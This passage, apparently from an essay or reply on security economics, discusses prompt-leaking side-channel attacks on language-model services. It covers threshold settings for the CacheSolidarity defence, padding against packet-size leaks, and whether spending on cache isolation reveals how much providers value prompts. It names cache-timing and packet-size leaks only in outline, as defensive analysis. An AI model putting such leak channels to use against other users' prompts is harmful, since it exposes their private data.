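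The recommended settings for CacheSolidarity show how such values can enter a technical choice. The system can switch off its protection when fast and slow replies are hard to tell apart, and an administrator sets the threshold. Pennas and colleagues recommend 80–100% for medical and legal services, 50–70% for customer support and similar uses, and 20–40% where speed matters most. In their test, attacks stopped succeeding at about 60%, so the lowest settings allow some successful attacks in return for speed. They may suit a service that is usually busy, since heavy traffic hides the signal, but choosing them still means valuing faster replies above the prompts that leak.

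Stated values can also expose inconsistencies. Suppose the same company pays for separate caches but refuses to spend $1,000 a year on padding that would prevent an equal expected loss. It is treating a prompt as more valuable when it leaks through the cache than through packet sizes. The company might have a good reason, such as a difference in who can attack, but it ought to be able to say what that reason is.

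This reply doesn't show that anyone can infer how much a company values information from its decisions. Pennas and colleagues attribute the cache boundaries at Microsoft's Azure and Amazon's Bedrock largely to compliance requirements. A provider that separates its customers to pass an audit may never have considered what their prompts are worth. An analyst who inferred a price from its spending would learn more about the cost of failing the audit than about the value of the prompts.
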